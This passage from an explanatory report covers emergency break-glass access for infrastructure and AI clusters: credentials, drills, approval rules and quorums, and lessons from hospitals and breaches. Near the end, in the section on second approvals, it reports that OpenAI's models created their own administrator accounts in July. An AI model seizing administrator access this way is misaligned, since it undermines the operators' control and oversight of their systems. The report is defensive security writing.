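For someone already locked out of the main route, the chance that the emergency route is also down is 1% if the two fail independently. If they share a tenth of their failures, the chance is almost 11%, or about one in nine.

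Adding a third route would help very little if it had the same weakness. Shared causes would still take down all three routes 0.1% of the time, and the third route would remove only most of the remaining 0.008%. Halving the proportion of shared failures would help far more, cutting the time without access from 0.11% to about 0.06%. An operator with money for one improvement should usually spend it on separating its two existing routes.

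The 1% and the tenth are only illustrative. Public records cannot supply real values, because companies write at length about outages in which their emergency routes failed and have less reason to describe those in which the routes worked. The risk also varies widely between faults. At Rogers, a failure of the central network was certain to disable the management network, which ran over it. A serious outage is more likely than a minor one to start in something that many other systems use, so the chance that the emergency route fails too may be well above one in nine during a major emergency.

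Routes that don't share a cable can still fail together if they use the same equipment. In March 2020, an undiscovered bug in a model of network device that Google used throughout its network caused a substantial regional outage. According to Walcer and colleagues, Google avoided a total outage because it could send its most important traffic over another backbone that still worked. Buying equipment from two manufacturers costs more and gives staff more to learn, but it may be worthwhile for an emergency route.

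### Cloudflare's remedy and Google's practice

Cloudflare responded by auditing the tools its staff need to monitor, debug and change the live network. It then set up backup authorisation for staff on 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. Previously, only a handful of people could use its break-glass routes, which reached only some of the tools.

It is sensible to start from the tools that responders need, because an emergency sign-in is of little use if the system it leads to is also down. Letting more people use the emergency routes should speed up repairs, especially at night, but it also gives an intruder more accounts to steal. Cloudflare has not described in detail how it protects this wider access.

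Google relies more on physical separation, through the self-contained racks that Joyner and colleagues describe. The racks provide remote access, local communications and alternative networking. The engineers also want a chat system with as few dependencies as possible. They note that conference calls, an old fallback, increasingly run over the internet, and that a simple self-hosted chat server is reliable but lacks some security features. They also warn against renewing emergency credentials only on a fixed schedule, since an outage may begin just before the old ones expire.

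An earlier Google outage is some evidence that separate facilities work. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a faulty configuration change that made most of the company's public services crash repeatedly and took down many internal tools. Some engineers thought the corporate network had failed and went to secure rooms with backup access to the live systems. Separate communication systems kept people in touch, and the backup tools worked, although the engineers needed more practice with them.

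The secure rooms probably did not end the outage, however. The engineer who had made the change happened to be watching the company's chat, noticed complaints about access, and reversed the change within five minutes of making it. Google attributes the quick recovery partly to luck. A longer outage would have better tested whether engineers in those rooms could repair the company's systems without their usual tools.

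### What can a drill show?

After small-team exercises, Cloudflare ran a drill across its engineering department on 7 April 2026, with more than 200 people taking part. It has not published how long they took to get in or how many failed. The drill is good evidence that many engineers have now used the backup routes at least once, but weaker evidence that the routes would work in another outage like the one in November.

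Drills are good at finding mundane problems, such as a missing permission. Microsoft recommends checking emergency accounts at least every 90 days, which should catch many of these. A drill that switches something off can also uncover dependencies that nobody knew about. Google once blocked access to one test database out of a hundred, and within minutes staff and customers lost access to key systems. Engineers stopped the test at once, but their untested procedure for reversing it failed, and restoring access another way took up to an hour. Google then fixed the software and began requiring proper testing of reversal procedures before any such experiment.

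Drills can test only the failures that their planners imagine. Facebook regularly ran "storm" exercises in which it switched off a service, a data centre or a whole region. These helped its engineers restore services safely on 4 October, when power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems. But no storm had simulated losing the whole backbone, so none had tested whether the out-of-band network could work without it. Rogers also held drills before its outage, but Xona Partners found that they had missed the lack of backup phones and of a backup link to the operations centre.

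Success in one situation is weak evidence that a procedure will work in a different one. Cloudflare's kill switch had worked well until staff used it on a new type of rule. Rogers first rated its seven-stage upgrade as high risk, but its software lowered the rating as each stage went well, and the sixth stage went ahead as low risk without laboratory testing.

Recovery is also hard to rehearse at full scale. *Emergency Response* describes another incident, in which a bug in Google's automation wiped the disks of machines at many small sites. The system for reinstalling machines could not handle thousands of them at once, and restoring most of the capacity took three days. A drill on a few dozen machines would probably not have exposed this problem. A large AI cluster could easily have the same problem if its staff have only practised reinstalling one rack.

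Even a perfect record of drills provides limited statistical evidence that emergency access will work. An operator that runs a successful drill every three months will have 20 successes after five years. If the drills are independent and realistic, that record is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 14%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take about 300 successes in a row. A drill with 200 people does not count as 200 separate tests, because a single broken login service would lock everyone out.

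Operators therefore also need to trace dependencies directly. Meta (2022) built BellJar, a framework for safely testing how its most basic systems depend on one another, arguing that theory and design documents could not settle the question. In June 2026, its engineers described further tools for finding dependencies that would prevent recovery. Atlassian, which makes workplace software, says it found and removed hundreds of critical risks through a similar analysis of its own platform. Such tools can check far more combinations than a team could rehearse, but they may miss a dependency that nobody has recorded, such as the staff's reliance on a single phone company.

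A useful drill for an AI cluster would cut participants off from several systems at once, such as the identity provider, the company network and the usual chat service, and measure how long they take to find and stop a particular job. After its December 2024 lockout, OpenAI promised regular exercises in replacing an entire cluster quickly, as well as tests of whether services could keep running longer without the control plane. These would test recovery at closer to full scale, but they are expensive because they occupy machines that could be training a model or serving customers. Most operators will probably have to combine a few large exercises with many small ones.

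## How do break-glass accounts work, and where are they weak?

A break-glass account is a powerful account that staff use only in emergencies, and every use triggers an alert. The name comes from fire alarms that people set off by breaking a pane of glass. The account skips some of the checks that guard ordinary accounts, because a fault in those checks may be the reason staff need it. Its power and the missing checks also make it dangerous if the wrong person gets access.

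Microsoft publishes detailed guidance on break-glass accounts for Entra ID, its identity provider. An AI company whose engineers sign in through Entra ID could follow it directly, and most of the rules have equivalents in other systems.

### Creating the accounts

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts, so that one lost or broken credential does not lock everyone out. It also recommends that both exist only in Entra ID. Many organisations copy their list of users from their own servers, or have Entra ID pass sign-ins to another identity provider (federation). An emergency account that relied on those servers or that provider would fail when they did.

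Each account permanently holds the Global Administrator role, which carries very wide rights. Ordinary administrators often have to activate this role for each task, a sensible precaution that Microsoft says can lock everyone out. When activation needs a colleague's approval but nobody has named any approvers, requests go to administrators whose role is already active. If everyone has to activate the role first, no one can approve the request. Holding the role permanently prevents this lockout, but it leaves the account's wide rights active at all times.

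If someone steals one break-glass account, staff can use a second one to disable it. But the thief could also use the stolen account to disable the second, so having two accounts protects better against accidents than against a takeover.

*Break glass account setup*, part of an Australian Signals Directorate template for secure cloud systems, has two break-glass accounts with identical settings, "Break Glass 1" and "Break Glass 2". Identical accounts are easy to manage, and if one key is lost, the other account still works. But having two does not protect against a mistake in their shared settings or an Entra ID outage. To reach its cluster during such an outage, an operator needs a credential that Entra ID does not check.

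Microsoft primarily recommends that break-glass accounts not be assigned to individuals, so that they still work when people leave. But the operator cannot tell from a shared account's log who used it. Microsoft therefore also allows each administrator to have a personal emergency account. This improves accountability and lets people work remotely, but the operator has to guard a larger number of powerful accounts.

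### Storing the credential

Microsoft recommends a passkey, which can be kept on a FIDO2 security key, a small device that proves it holds a secret without revealing it. The key responds only to the genuine sign-in page, so a fake page can't collect anything useful from it. An organisation that already runs its own certificate authority can use certificates instead, but it then has to consider whether that authority will work in an emergency.

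A break-glass account should use a different sign-in method from the one administrators use every day. If they normally approve sign-ins on their phones, a phone network outage could lock them all out at once, and a break-glass account that relied on the same phones would not work either. For the same reason, staff should not tie the account to anyone's personal device.

The credential must not expire, and the account must be exempt from automated clean-up of unused accounts. Clean-up helps keep intruders from exploiting forgotten accounts, so the exemption removes that protection.

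Staff keep the keys in fireproof safes in separate, secure places so that one fire or burglary should not take both keys, although each extra safe is another place to break into. Microsoft also tells organisations to change the combinations regularly and whenever someone with access leaves. Safes slow down access, because an engineer at home at 3 a.m. has to travel to one. Staff also need to be able to find the combination without the system that has failed. In 2012, Google made the mistake of keeping a combination in the password manager that had failed.

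Google restricts both who can use break-glass access and where they can use it. Barrett and colleagues recommend that, in general, only the engineers responsible for keeping a service running should have this access. Google's network normally gives a device no extra trust because of where it is connected, but the emergency route trusts connections from a few "panic rooms", which have additional physical access controls to compensate. An intruder with a stolen password would therefore also have to get into the building, but engineers would have to get there too before they could use this route in an emergency.

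### Deciding to use it, and signing in

Under Microsoft's guidance, staff should use break-glass accounts only when nobody can use the normal administrator accounts. This rule is clear in a lockout, but in a takeover the normal accounts may still work even though staff no longer trust them. People who read the rule literally could then lose time arguing about whether they can use the break-glass accounts. An operator should state in advance that a suspected takeover is a sufficient reason, and name the people who can decide. It can also require a second person's approval.

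The person then takes a key from the safe and signs in. For ordinary users, Entra ID applies Conditional Access, a set of rules that can refuse a sign-in if, for example, the laptop does not meet the company's security standards. Microsoft recommends excluding emergency accounts from every rule that could block them. Otherwise, one badly written rule could lock out all the administrators, including those trying to correct it.

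The exclusion also means that someone who steals the key faces fewer obstacles than someone who steals an ordinary engineer's credentials. Microsoft requires staff to use the account only from a designated secure workstation, but organizations commonly enforce such rules through Conditional Access, so for an excluded account the rule may depend largely on people obeying it. Microsoft suggests putting the accounts in a dedicated group and excluding the group. Anyone who can change the group's membership can then exempt other accounts, so it is worth setting a separate alert for changes to the group.

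### The alert

In Microsoft's example, a monitoring service searches the sign-in log at regular intervals for sign-ins by the emergency accounts. A single sign-in raises an alert of the highest severity and notifies other administrators by email, text message or phone call. This rule works because the accounts have no everyday use. For an ordinary administrator's account, the software would have to identify which of many sign-ins were unusual.

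However, the alert does not stop an intruder, who can act until the next search runs and then until staff respond. In OpenAI's case on 19 July, staff took more than five hours to respond. The alert also depends on the log and the monitoring service, either of which could be down in a serious outage. Staff who open the safe should therefore tell their colleagues directly.

A real emergency can also hide an intruder's use of the account. Administrators who expect alerts because a colleague is using it may not question an extra one. They should match each sign-in to a named person who can confirm it.

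The same problem affects the check that Microsoft recommends at least every 90 days and after staff changes. Staff sign in, carry out an administrative task, confirm that the alert arrives, and update the list of people allowed to use the account. This uncovers a broken key or a new blocking rule before an emergency. But staff have to take the key out of its safe and warn the security team to expect an alert, so for a short time a real theft could look like part of the exercise, much as OpenAI's alert of 27 June looked like part of a hacking test.

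### The review, and replacing the credential

After any use of a break-glass account, Microsoft wants a review team to preserve the logs and decide whether the use was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. The team then checks whether the person's actions fitted the purpose. That check is hard after an interactive session, which leaves little useful record.

Google usually gives this job to the person's own team. According to Barrett and colleagues, a team might go through the past week's break-glass events at its regular meeting. Colleagues understand the work, so they can notice when someone keeps opening a resource they probably don't need. But they may also be friends with the person whose access they review. A central team at Google separately looks for outside intruders, whose actions may seem harmless to each team that sees only a few of them.

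Google also attaches a structured reference, such as the number of a fault report, to events in its audit logs. Software can then check whether the person's actions match the stated reason, which would be hard with free text. The reviews also help identify tasks that probably need a safer everyday tool because they repeatedly require breaking the glass.

Microsoft has no rule for replacing the credential after use. This is a fairly small gap for a security key, because using the key does not reveal its secret and staff can see whether it is back in the safe. The gap is larger for a password or certificate file, because someone has typed it or copied it to a laptop, possibly on a network that an intruder was watching. Staff should replace it once the emergency is over and test the new one before they cancel the old one.

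### How long should an emergency credential last?

Google's engineers accept long-lived emergency credentials because short-lived ones may expire during an outage. The longer lifetime can also help someone who steals a credential, and how much it helps depends partly on how often the operator issues new ones.

Suppose a credential lasts 13 days and staff receive a new one every 7 days. If an outage stops renewals just before a new credential is due, the current one still works for 6 days, so the operator can count on at least that much access. A thief who copies the credential can use it for 6 to 13 days, depending on when they copy it. If the credential instead lasts 7 days and staff receive a new one every day, the operator can still count on 6 days, but the thief gets at most 7.

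The time a credential is guaranteed to work is its lifetime minus the interval between renewals, and a thief can always use it for at least that long. More frequent renewal can remove any extra time the thief has, but it can't remove the guaranteed time. Frequent renewal also requires a system that constantly delivers new credentials, so it won't work for a key that sits in a safe for months.

Another approach is to revoke credentials individually instead of relying on expiry. Joyner and colleagues describe how Google's internal servers identify themselves to one another with certificates that have no expiry date and check them against a list of revoked ones. Joyner and colleagues would rather omit the expiry date from a cluster's login keys than have staff switch off certificate checks during a recovery. They also advise against a separate revocation list for emergencies, because a rarely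 used list is less likely to work when staff need it.

One proposed compromise is to make credentials expire according to a counter instead of the clock. The counter normally advances at a steady pace, and old credentials stop working as it advances. During an outage, staff can stop the counter so that nobody's access expires while they make repairs. An intruder might try to do lasting damage by advancing the counter rapidly. To prevent this, the design limits the counter's speed and sets its maximum so high that it could not be reached for billions of years.

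### Emergency credentials in Kubernetes and the cloud

Administrators can use an Entra ID emergency account to repair the sign-in service, but the account does not necessarily give them rights inside a cluster. Microsoft notes that most organisations also need emergency accounts for their other critical systems, and advises keeping the emergency access routes for cloud and on-site systems independent of each other.

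Kubernetes has its own emergency credential. Kubeadm, a standard setup tool, creates an administrator certificate when engineers use it to install a cluster. The certificate belongs to a built-in group called system:masters, as did the shared credential in the Hugging Face intrusion. The cluster's own certificate authority signs the certificate, so it works when the identity provider is down. It also works if someone has broken the permission rules, because members of the group bypass authorisation checks. Kubernetes' documentation calls the group a break-glass measure and recommends moving the certificate file somewhere safe.

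This certificate is one of the hardest credentials to revoke. Kubernetes has no list of revoked certificates, and removing the holder's permissions has no effect because the holder bypasses the permission checks. Staff can wait for the certificate to expire, which with kubeadm takes a year by default, or they can replace the certificate authority. Replacing it also invalidates the certificates that the servers use to talk to the control plane. On a cluster with thousands of servers that is a large job, and a mistake could cause a lockout. An Entra ID account is much easier to revoke because an administrator can disable it in one place, although open sessions may last a little longer.

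The certificate and its private key are also ordinary files by default, so someone can copy them. An operator that follows Microsoft's advice and puts them in a safe would not notice a copy made earlier.

Even a valid certificate is useless if the API server cannot respond, as in OpenAI's lockout of December 2024.

Azure Kubernetes Service, Microsoft's managed version of Kubernetes, has a similar local administrator credential alongside its Entra ID sign-in. Operators can turn it off, which removes a shared credential whose use is hard to trace to a person but leaves them dependent on Entra ID. To cancel copies that people already hold, operators have to replace the cluster's certificates, which can interrupt its work. An operator that keeps the local credential for emergencies should decide in advance when it could accept that interruption.

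Each Amazon Web Services account has a root user with its own password, which does not rely on the company's single sign-on. The account's ordinary permission rules cannot limit the root user. If the password is stolen, the owner can change it quickly, so the root user is easier to recover than a stolen Kubernetes certificate. Until then, however, the thief could do far more than with a certificate, including closing the account.

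### What hospitals found about overuse

Hospitals were studying break-glass access before AI companies existed. Doctors and nurses cannot always predict whose records they will need. They therefore have to be able to bypass the usual limits on access in emergencies and other unexpected situations, according to *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a Norwegian doctoral thesis.

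*A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Rostad and Edsberg, 2006) analysed the access logs of a hospital records system that made heavy use of exceptions, which let staff bypass the normal access controls. It concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Auditing the log for misuse was also unrealistic, because it was huge and many of the recorded reasons were uninformative or came from a fixed list.

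A later Norwegian study, *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), separated two kinds of exception. Staff used the general exception when they had an ordinary need for a record that the system had not foreseen, and emergency access only in true emergencies. Over one month at eight hospitals, staff used the general exception 54,096 times, which was 17% of all record views, and emergency access 67 times.

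The 67 emergencies are encouraging. Staff may have kept the emergency route for emergencies because they could use the general exception for unexpected but routine needs, although the study had no comparison group without that exception. An AI company could similarly give engineers an ordinary way to request extra rights for unusual tasks, so that they have no reason to use a break-glass account for them.

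From May 2009, São João hospital in Porto, Portugal, limited reports containing genetic information to a small authorised group, at first 11 doctors. Anyone else saw a warning and had to give a reason to break the glass and continue. Their superiors received a weekly summary by email. Farinha, Cruz-Correia and colleagues studied the first 15 weeks in *From Legislation to Practice*. Doctors outside the group made 385 attempts to open the reports and broke the glass in 208 of them, or 54%. The researchers expected that, in time, only people who really needed a report would continue past the warning.

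The proportion hardly changed. Ferreira, Farinha and colleagues, in *Log Analysis of Human Computer Interactions Regarding Break The Glass Accesses*, followed the same system until the end of 2012 and counted 5,608 attempts by people outside the group. They broke the glass in 3,071 of them, or 55%, about 70 times a month. The warning had some effect, since users gave up in the other 45% of cases and all such attempts had previously succeeded. It is unclear how many of those who gave up had a good reason to see the report.

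Users soon began giving reasons out of habit. Of the three people who broke the glass most often, one claimed urgency almost every time and another always claimed to belong in the authorised group. The third typed 124 times that they had ordered the patient's test. These reasons may all have been true. A doctor who orders a test should probably be able to see its result, so the authorised group may have been too small. In that case, the remedy is to correct the ordinary permissions, since more warnings would only teach people to click through them.

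Heavy use also defeats the review. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System recorded more than 4 million accesses to patient records in one week. The paper proposes software that looks for a likely explanation for each access, so that people need to examine only those left unexplained. Hystad describes a Norwegian trial of a related method, in which software scored about 7.3 million record lookups for unusual patterns. It gave 150 especially high scores, and managers followed up 29. People can investigate that many, but the lookups with low scores may also have included misuse.

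Close monitoring can also discourage people who ought to act. In one survey that Hystad cites, 5.1% of respondents had at least once avoided reading information they should have read, because the system would log it. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had kept them from reading such information. An engineer who expects an interrogation after every alert might similarly wait too long to open the safe. Operators should make clear that using the account in good faith will not count against anyone, even if it proves unnecessary.

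The hospital figures are a poor guide to how often AI clusters will need break-glass access. The Porto system had about 2,300 active users, and each use of break-glass access opened one report. A cluster's emergency account might have a dozen authorised users and control the whole cluster. It should be used only a few times a year, mostly for drills, which is rare enough for staff to phone someone about every alert. If use approaches Porto's 70 times a month, the account has become an everyday tool, and an alert will no longer be much of a sign that something unusual is happening.

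### Misuse of dormant accounts

Some trusted hospital staff also misuse the access they have. *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* reports that in the first seven months of 2018, the monitoring system at a large academic medical centre flagged 444 employees for opening the records of patients they were not treating. These employees were not using break-glass access, but a company's administrators might also open a colleague's files out of curiosity.

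It is unclear how often intruders use break-glass accounts, since companies that suffer such thefts have little reason to publicise the details. The closest evidence comes from forgotten accounts. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that a Russian state-backed group had been in its systems since late November, having got in through an old test account that had no second sign-in factor. The group also used an old test application with extensive rights, and read some senior executives' email. Microsoft removed the group's access and promised to apply its current security standards to its older systems.

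In another case, a Singapore court heard that a former employee of NCS, a technology company, had used administrator credentials that still worked after the job ended. The former employee signed in repeatedly from January 2023 and deleted 180 virtual test servers that March. NCS put its losses at more than S$900,000.

Neither company intended these accounts for emergencies, and neither seems to have watched them closely. A properly run break-glass account has the same dangerous combination of strong rights and long disuse, but its first sign-in raises an alert. Such an alert could have given staff at both companies weeks of warning.

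## Does requiring two people make emergency access safer?

Two-person integrity is a rule that no one may perform a sensitive action or hold a sensitive item alone. For emergency access, it could mean requiring a second engineer to approve each use of a break-glass account, or requiring two people to open the safe. The rule protects against mistakes, dishonest employees, and thieves who have stolen one credential. It also hinders the rightful operators, who have to find a second person during an emergency.

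The best-known use of the two-person rule is in the US military's handling of nuclear weapons. No one may be alone with a weapon, and in the underground control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, at switches too far apart for one person to reach both. US security rules also expect each person to be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the underlying problem the "always/never dilemma". The weapons must always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise, and measures that help with one requirement tend to hurt the other. Emergency access to a cluster involves the same conflict on a smaller scale.

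In computing, requiring two people to approve an action is usually called dual authorisation. The US standards agency, NIST, includes it in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, which requires two authorised people to approve certain commands before a system carries them out. A related control applies the same requirement to deleting backups, the step that put Code Spaces out of business. NIST suggests rotating the duty among staff to make collusion harder. NIST also tells organisations to consider the risk of requiring two people where safety depends on an immediate response.

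### Google's approval system

Google (2024) describes how it limits what its staff can do to its live services. For the most sensitive services, such as the systems that establish identity, even emergency access normally needs a colleague's approval.

An engineer who may need powerful rights has standing permission only to request them. The engineer gives a business reason, which for sufficiently sensitive services must refer to an ongoing emergency. If another authorised person approves, the engineer receives the rights for a limited time, typically less than a day.

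Most work does not require even temporary rights. Engineers send their commands to tools that Google calls safe proxies, which accept only listed commands and run them on the engineer's behalf. A harmless command, such as one that shows how much capacity a service is using, can run at once, while a command that deletes data or shuts down a service needs approval first. Teams that can't predict which commands they will need can run unlisted ones through a similar tool after a colleague approves them.

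A single command is easier to approve than a day of broad access. Barrett and colleagues note that approvers can be much more confident about what they are authorising when the action is narrow and well defined. An approver who grants a powerful role for a day is mostly vouching for the person who receives it.

Google also requires peer review of the code and configuration that its sensitive services run. Without that review, an engineer could change a program alone and would have little need to ask for access to it. Not every Google service has all these controls yet, and the company says some need more time to adopt them.

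### The exception for lockouts

Google lets a person act alone only to end a lockout. The approval system needs a working network and a colleague who can sign in. Without this exception, engineers could not repair the system while it was down, because the repair itself would need approval. While reducing direct access to its machines, Google also found that its more sophisticated tools might be unavailable in an unforeseen disaster.

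The exception uses login keys that Google creates through a separate process it can audit. Google stores the keys offline on tamper-resistant hardware, so an intruder on the network cannot simply copy them, and logs a complete transcript of every session that uses them.

These measures protect the keys well until someone takes them out. After that, one person has broad access, and a transcript can only help colleagues find out later what that person did. Google does not say in its description how many people can use the keys, or whether fetching them takes more than one person.

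An operator could require a second person without relying on software by fitting the safe with two locks and giving each key to a different person. This would be of little use unless the second person stayed to watch the session. Both people would also have to travel to the safe, which would add delay to an already slow process.

### The attack on Stryker

On 11 March 2026, attackers erased computers throughout Stryker, a large American maker of medical equipment, through the company's own device-management service, Microsoft Intune. Companies use such services to set up staff laptops and phones remotely and to erase lost ones. According to SOCRadar, a security company, public reports suggest that the attackers took over one administrator's account and created another with the highest level of rights. Stryker has not confirmed this.

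Sources differ widely on how many devices the attackers erased. Handala, a group that researchers link to Iran, claimed more than 200,000 servers, mobile devices and other systems, according to *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware* (Paganini, 2026). SOCRadar repeats a figure of nearly 80,000 devices in three hours, which the news site BleepingComputer got from an unnamed source. In the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, mentioned 40,000 laptops and an unspecified number of other computers and phones, which is compatible with a total of 80,000. The attackers' figure is the least reliable because they had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

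Stryker could not make products for almost three weeks. MedTech Dive reported that operations did not return to normal until the first week of April. Stryker wrote in its *Customer Updates* (2026) that its teams had acted quickly to "regain access" and remove the intruder, so the takeover apparently caused some lockout too. The company had first reported finding no malware, but on 23 March it said the attackers had used a malicious file to hide what they were doing.

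A week after the attack, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), urged organisations to require approval from a second administrative account for high-impact actions such as erasing devices. This is good advice for actions that are routine on one machine but disastrous on thousands. Staff can usually wait a few minutes to erase a lost laptop. An administrator of an AI cluster may be able to reinstall thousands of servers through a similar central service, and would usually have time to ask a colleague first.

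Requiring two people can also restrain trusted employees. In November 2023, an infrastructure engineer cut off the other administrators at Messer North America, a supplier of industrial gases, and demanded about $750,000. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) reports that investigators found plans to delete 13 administrator accounts and change administrator passwords on 254 servers and 3,284 workstations. Public records do not establish how much of this succeeded or how long the lockout lasted. A judge sentenced the engineer to 32 months in prison in September 2026. If deleting an administrator account had required a colleague's approval, the engineer would have had to find an accomplice or deceive someone.

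### Can an intruder supply the second approval?

NIST's control calls for two people, but CISA's advice calls for a second account, and an intruder who can create administrators may also be able to create the approver. NSB Cyber's *Lessons from the Stryker Incident and Microsoft 365 Recommendations* raises this objection to its own advice and concedes that the objection is correct by default. If the reports about Stryker are right, the attackers had already created a second powerful account, so a basic approval rule might have delayed them only briefly.

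The objection is weaker against a carefully configured system. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains that the rule applies even to the highest-ranking administrators, that nobody can approve their own request, and that approvers must belong to a designated group. An operator can also require approval for changes to administrators' roles and to the approval rules themselves. After the attack, Microsoft (2026) recommended requiring approval first for role changes and device erasure. These settings control changes only within the device-management service, so the operator needs equally strict rules in the identity provider, where it creates accounts and assigns people to groups.

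An operator could go further by raising an alert whenever someone becomes an approver and making new approvers wait a day before their approval counts. This would give staff time to notice an approver whom nobody had appointed. The operator could also require approvers to touch a physical security key that they had collected in person. This matters for AI clusters because the intruder may be software, which cannot touch a key, although it might persuade an employee to do so. OpenAI's models created their own administrator accounts in July, so a rule that only required approval from two accounts would have offered little protection against them.

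Two real people can also share a security weakness. Barrett and colleagues point out that in a large organisation all the approvers often use the same centrally managed workstations, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise several. To counter this, Google has the person who makes a very risky request confirm it on a phone with stronger security. A dishonest employee could still confirm their own request, so Barrett and colleagues suggest combining this check with a second person's approval.

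### How many key holders should there be?

A quorum is the number of key holders, out of a larger group, who must act together. Suppose an operator has three key holders, each reachable 90% of the time and each with a 2% chance of having been compromised by an intruder.

If any one of the three holders is enough, access fails only when all three are unreachable, which happens 0.1% of the time (0.1³). But an intruder then needs to compromise only one holder, which has a 5.9% chance (1 − 0.98³). If two are needed, access is available 97.2% of the time, because all three are reachable 72.9% of the time (0.9³) and exactly two are reachable 24.3% of the time (3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The chance that an intruder has compromised at least two is 0.12%.

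| Who must act | Access available | Misuse possible |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 90% | 2% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 5.9% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.04% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.12% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0008% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.008% |

Requiring any two of three key holders is better on both measures than relying on one person. Most of the gain in availability comes from the spare holder. An operator that adopts a two-person rule with only two holders will be locked out almost a fifth of the time. Requiring any three of five is better still on both measures, but the operator must then issue and protect five keys.

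Two key holders are also more likely to be available if the operator always has one on shift. That person needs only one of the other two, and at least one of them is reachable 99% of the time.

A quorum also affects speed. Suppose each of three holders takes 10 minutes on average to answer a call, with exponentially distributed waiting times, as engineers often assume in such models. On average, the first holder answers after 3.3 minutes, the second after 8.3 and the third after 18.3. Waiting for all three therefore takes more than twice as long as waiting for two, even when everyone is reachable.

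All these figures assume that one holder being compromised or unreachable doesn't make it more likely that another is. That assumption fails if the holders share workstations, use the same phone company, attend the same company party, or answer to a manager none of them dares refuse. Suppose a tenth of each holder's 2% risk comes from something that compromises all three at once. The chance of misuse under the two-of-three rule rises from 0.12% to about 0.30%. If all three must act, it rises from 0.0008% to about 0.20%, or 250 times the original figure. Requiring the third person then lowers the chance of misuse by only a tenth of a percentage point, and access is still available just 73% of the time.

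Shared causes do less harm to availability on an ordinary day. If a tenth of each holder's unreachable time has a common cause, the two-of-three rule still gives access about 96.7% of the time. But in an emergency like the Rogers outage, which cut off most of the staff's own phones, a quorum that relied on phones would have had little chance of assembling.

### Missing key holders

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for people who study codes and encryption, held an online election in which counting the ballots required all three trustees. Each trustee held part of the key, and one lost their part, so nobody could recover the result. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* quotes the association's explanation that requiring all three parts kept any two trustees from colluding to decide the result or read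 individual votes.

heise online's *WTF* observes that the cryptographers apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The arithmetic was against them. If each trustee has a 1% chance of losing a key, a rule that needs all three fails about 3% of the time, and a rule that needs any two fails about 0.03% of the time. The association switched to two of three and held a new vote from 21 November to 20 December, NDTV reported, and the trustee resigned. Any two trustees could now collude, which the association evidently decided to accept.

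An association can repeat a vote, but an operator that loses too many parts of the key to its backups may lose access to those backups permanently. The operator should therefore regularly ask each holder to prove that their part still works.

Sometimes the holders still exist but the system no longer recognises them. Microsoft warns of a lockout in which nobody can approve an administrator's request for rights. This can also happen when all the named approvers have been removed from the company's directory, and the operator may not notice until it needs an approval.

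Intune has similar problems. It periodically removes members from an approver group that has no role of its own. A rule that requires approval for role changes can also cause a deadlock, in which staff need approval to make the change that would let anyone approve. To fix this, Microsoft recommends deleting the rule, waiting three to five minutes, correcting the roles and then restoring the rule. To avoid it, Microsoft advises setting up this rule last, after checking that the others work. Deleting an approval rule is itself a powerful override, so it should trigger its own alert.

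Smaller inconveniences would also matter in an emergency. Intune does not notify approvers of a new request, so the requester has to phone them. After approval, the requester has to return to complete the change, and a request expires after three days without further action. An operator could find most of these problems by occasionally sending a harmless request through the whole process at night.

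### What did the approvers see?

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai, even though several people had to approve each transfer from the wallet. The approvers saw what looked like a routine transfer on their screens, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit covered its customers' losses within about three days, largely by borrowing and buying cryptocurrency, and the company that supplied the approval software rebuilt its systems and replaced its credentials.

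The approvers were real people who followed the rule, but the rule failed because they all relied on the same false information. Nobody had to steal their keys or bribe them. Adding more approvers would not have helped if they had looked at the same display. In terms of the calculation above, almost all the risk was shared.

The military requirement that each person be able to recognise an unauthorised step therefore matters as much as the number of people. For a cluster, an approver should see the exact command, on a device and through software that the requester's systems do not control. Google's narrow commands make checking easier, because a person can check "restart server 14" on a phone but not a long script. During a suspected takeover, approvers should also phone the requester, since someone else may be using the requester's account.

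### Do extra guards make people less careful?

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), argued that adding guards at nuclear sites can make the sites less secure. Each new guard is another possible thief. Guards may also pay less attention because they assume someone else is watching, and managers who feel safer may take more risks.

A quorum protects well against dishonest guards. In the example, the risk rises from 2% to 5.9% when any of three people can act alone, but falls well below 2% when two of them must agree. However, a quorum may make approvers less attentive, because they know someone else will also review the request.

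Requiring a second approver adds little safety if it makes each person much less careful. Suppose one careful approver catches 90% of bad requests and lets through 10%. Two equally careful approvers, judging independently, would let through 1%. But if each catches only 70% because the other is there, they let through 9% (0.3 × 0.3), almost as many as one careful approver working alone.

Real inattention can be at least that bad. In August 2007, US Air Force staff at Minot, North Dakota, mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and its crew flew them to Louisiana. The Air Force had some of the strictest two-person rules in the world, and several people in turn should have checked the missiles before take-off, but about 36 hours passed before anyone realised that they carried nuclear warheads.

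Experiments have found the effect in milder forms. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latané, Williams and Harkins asked students to shout as loudly as they could while unable to see or hear one another. Students who believed one other person was shouting made 82% as much noise as they did alone, and those who believed five others were shouting made 74%. These results may not apply to reviewing commands, since shouting is a very different task and few people care how well they shout.

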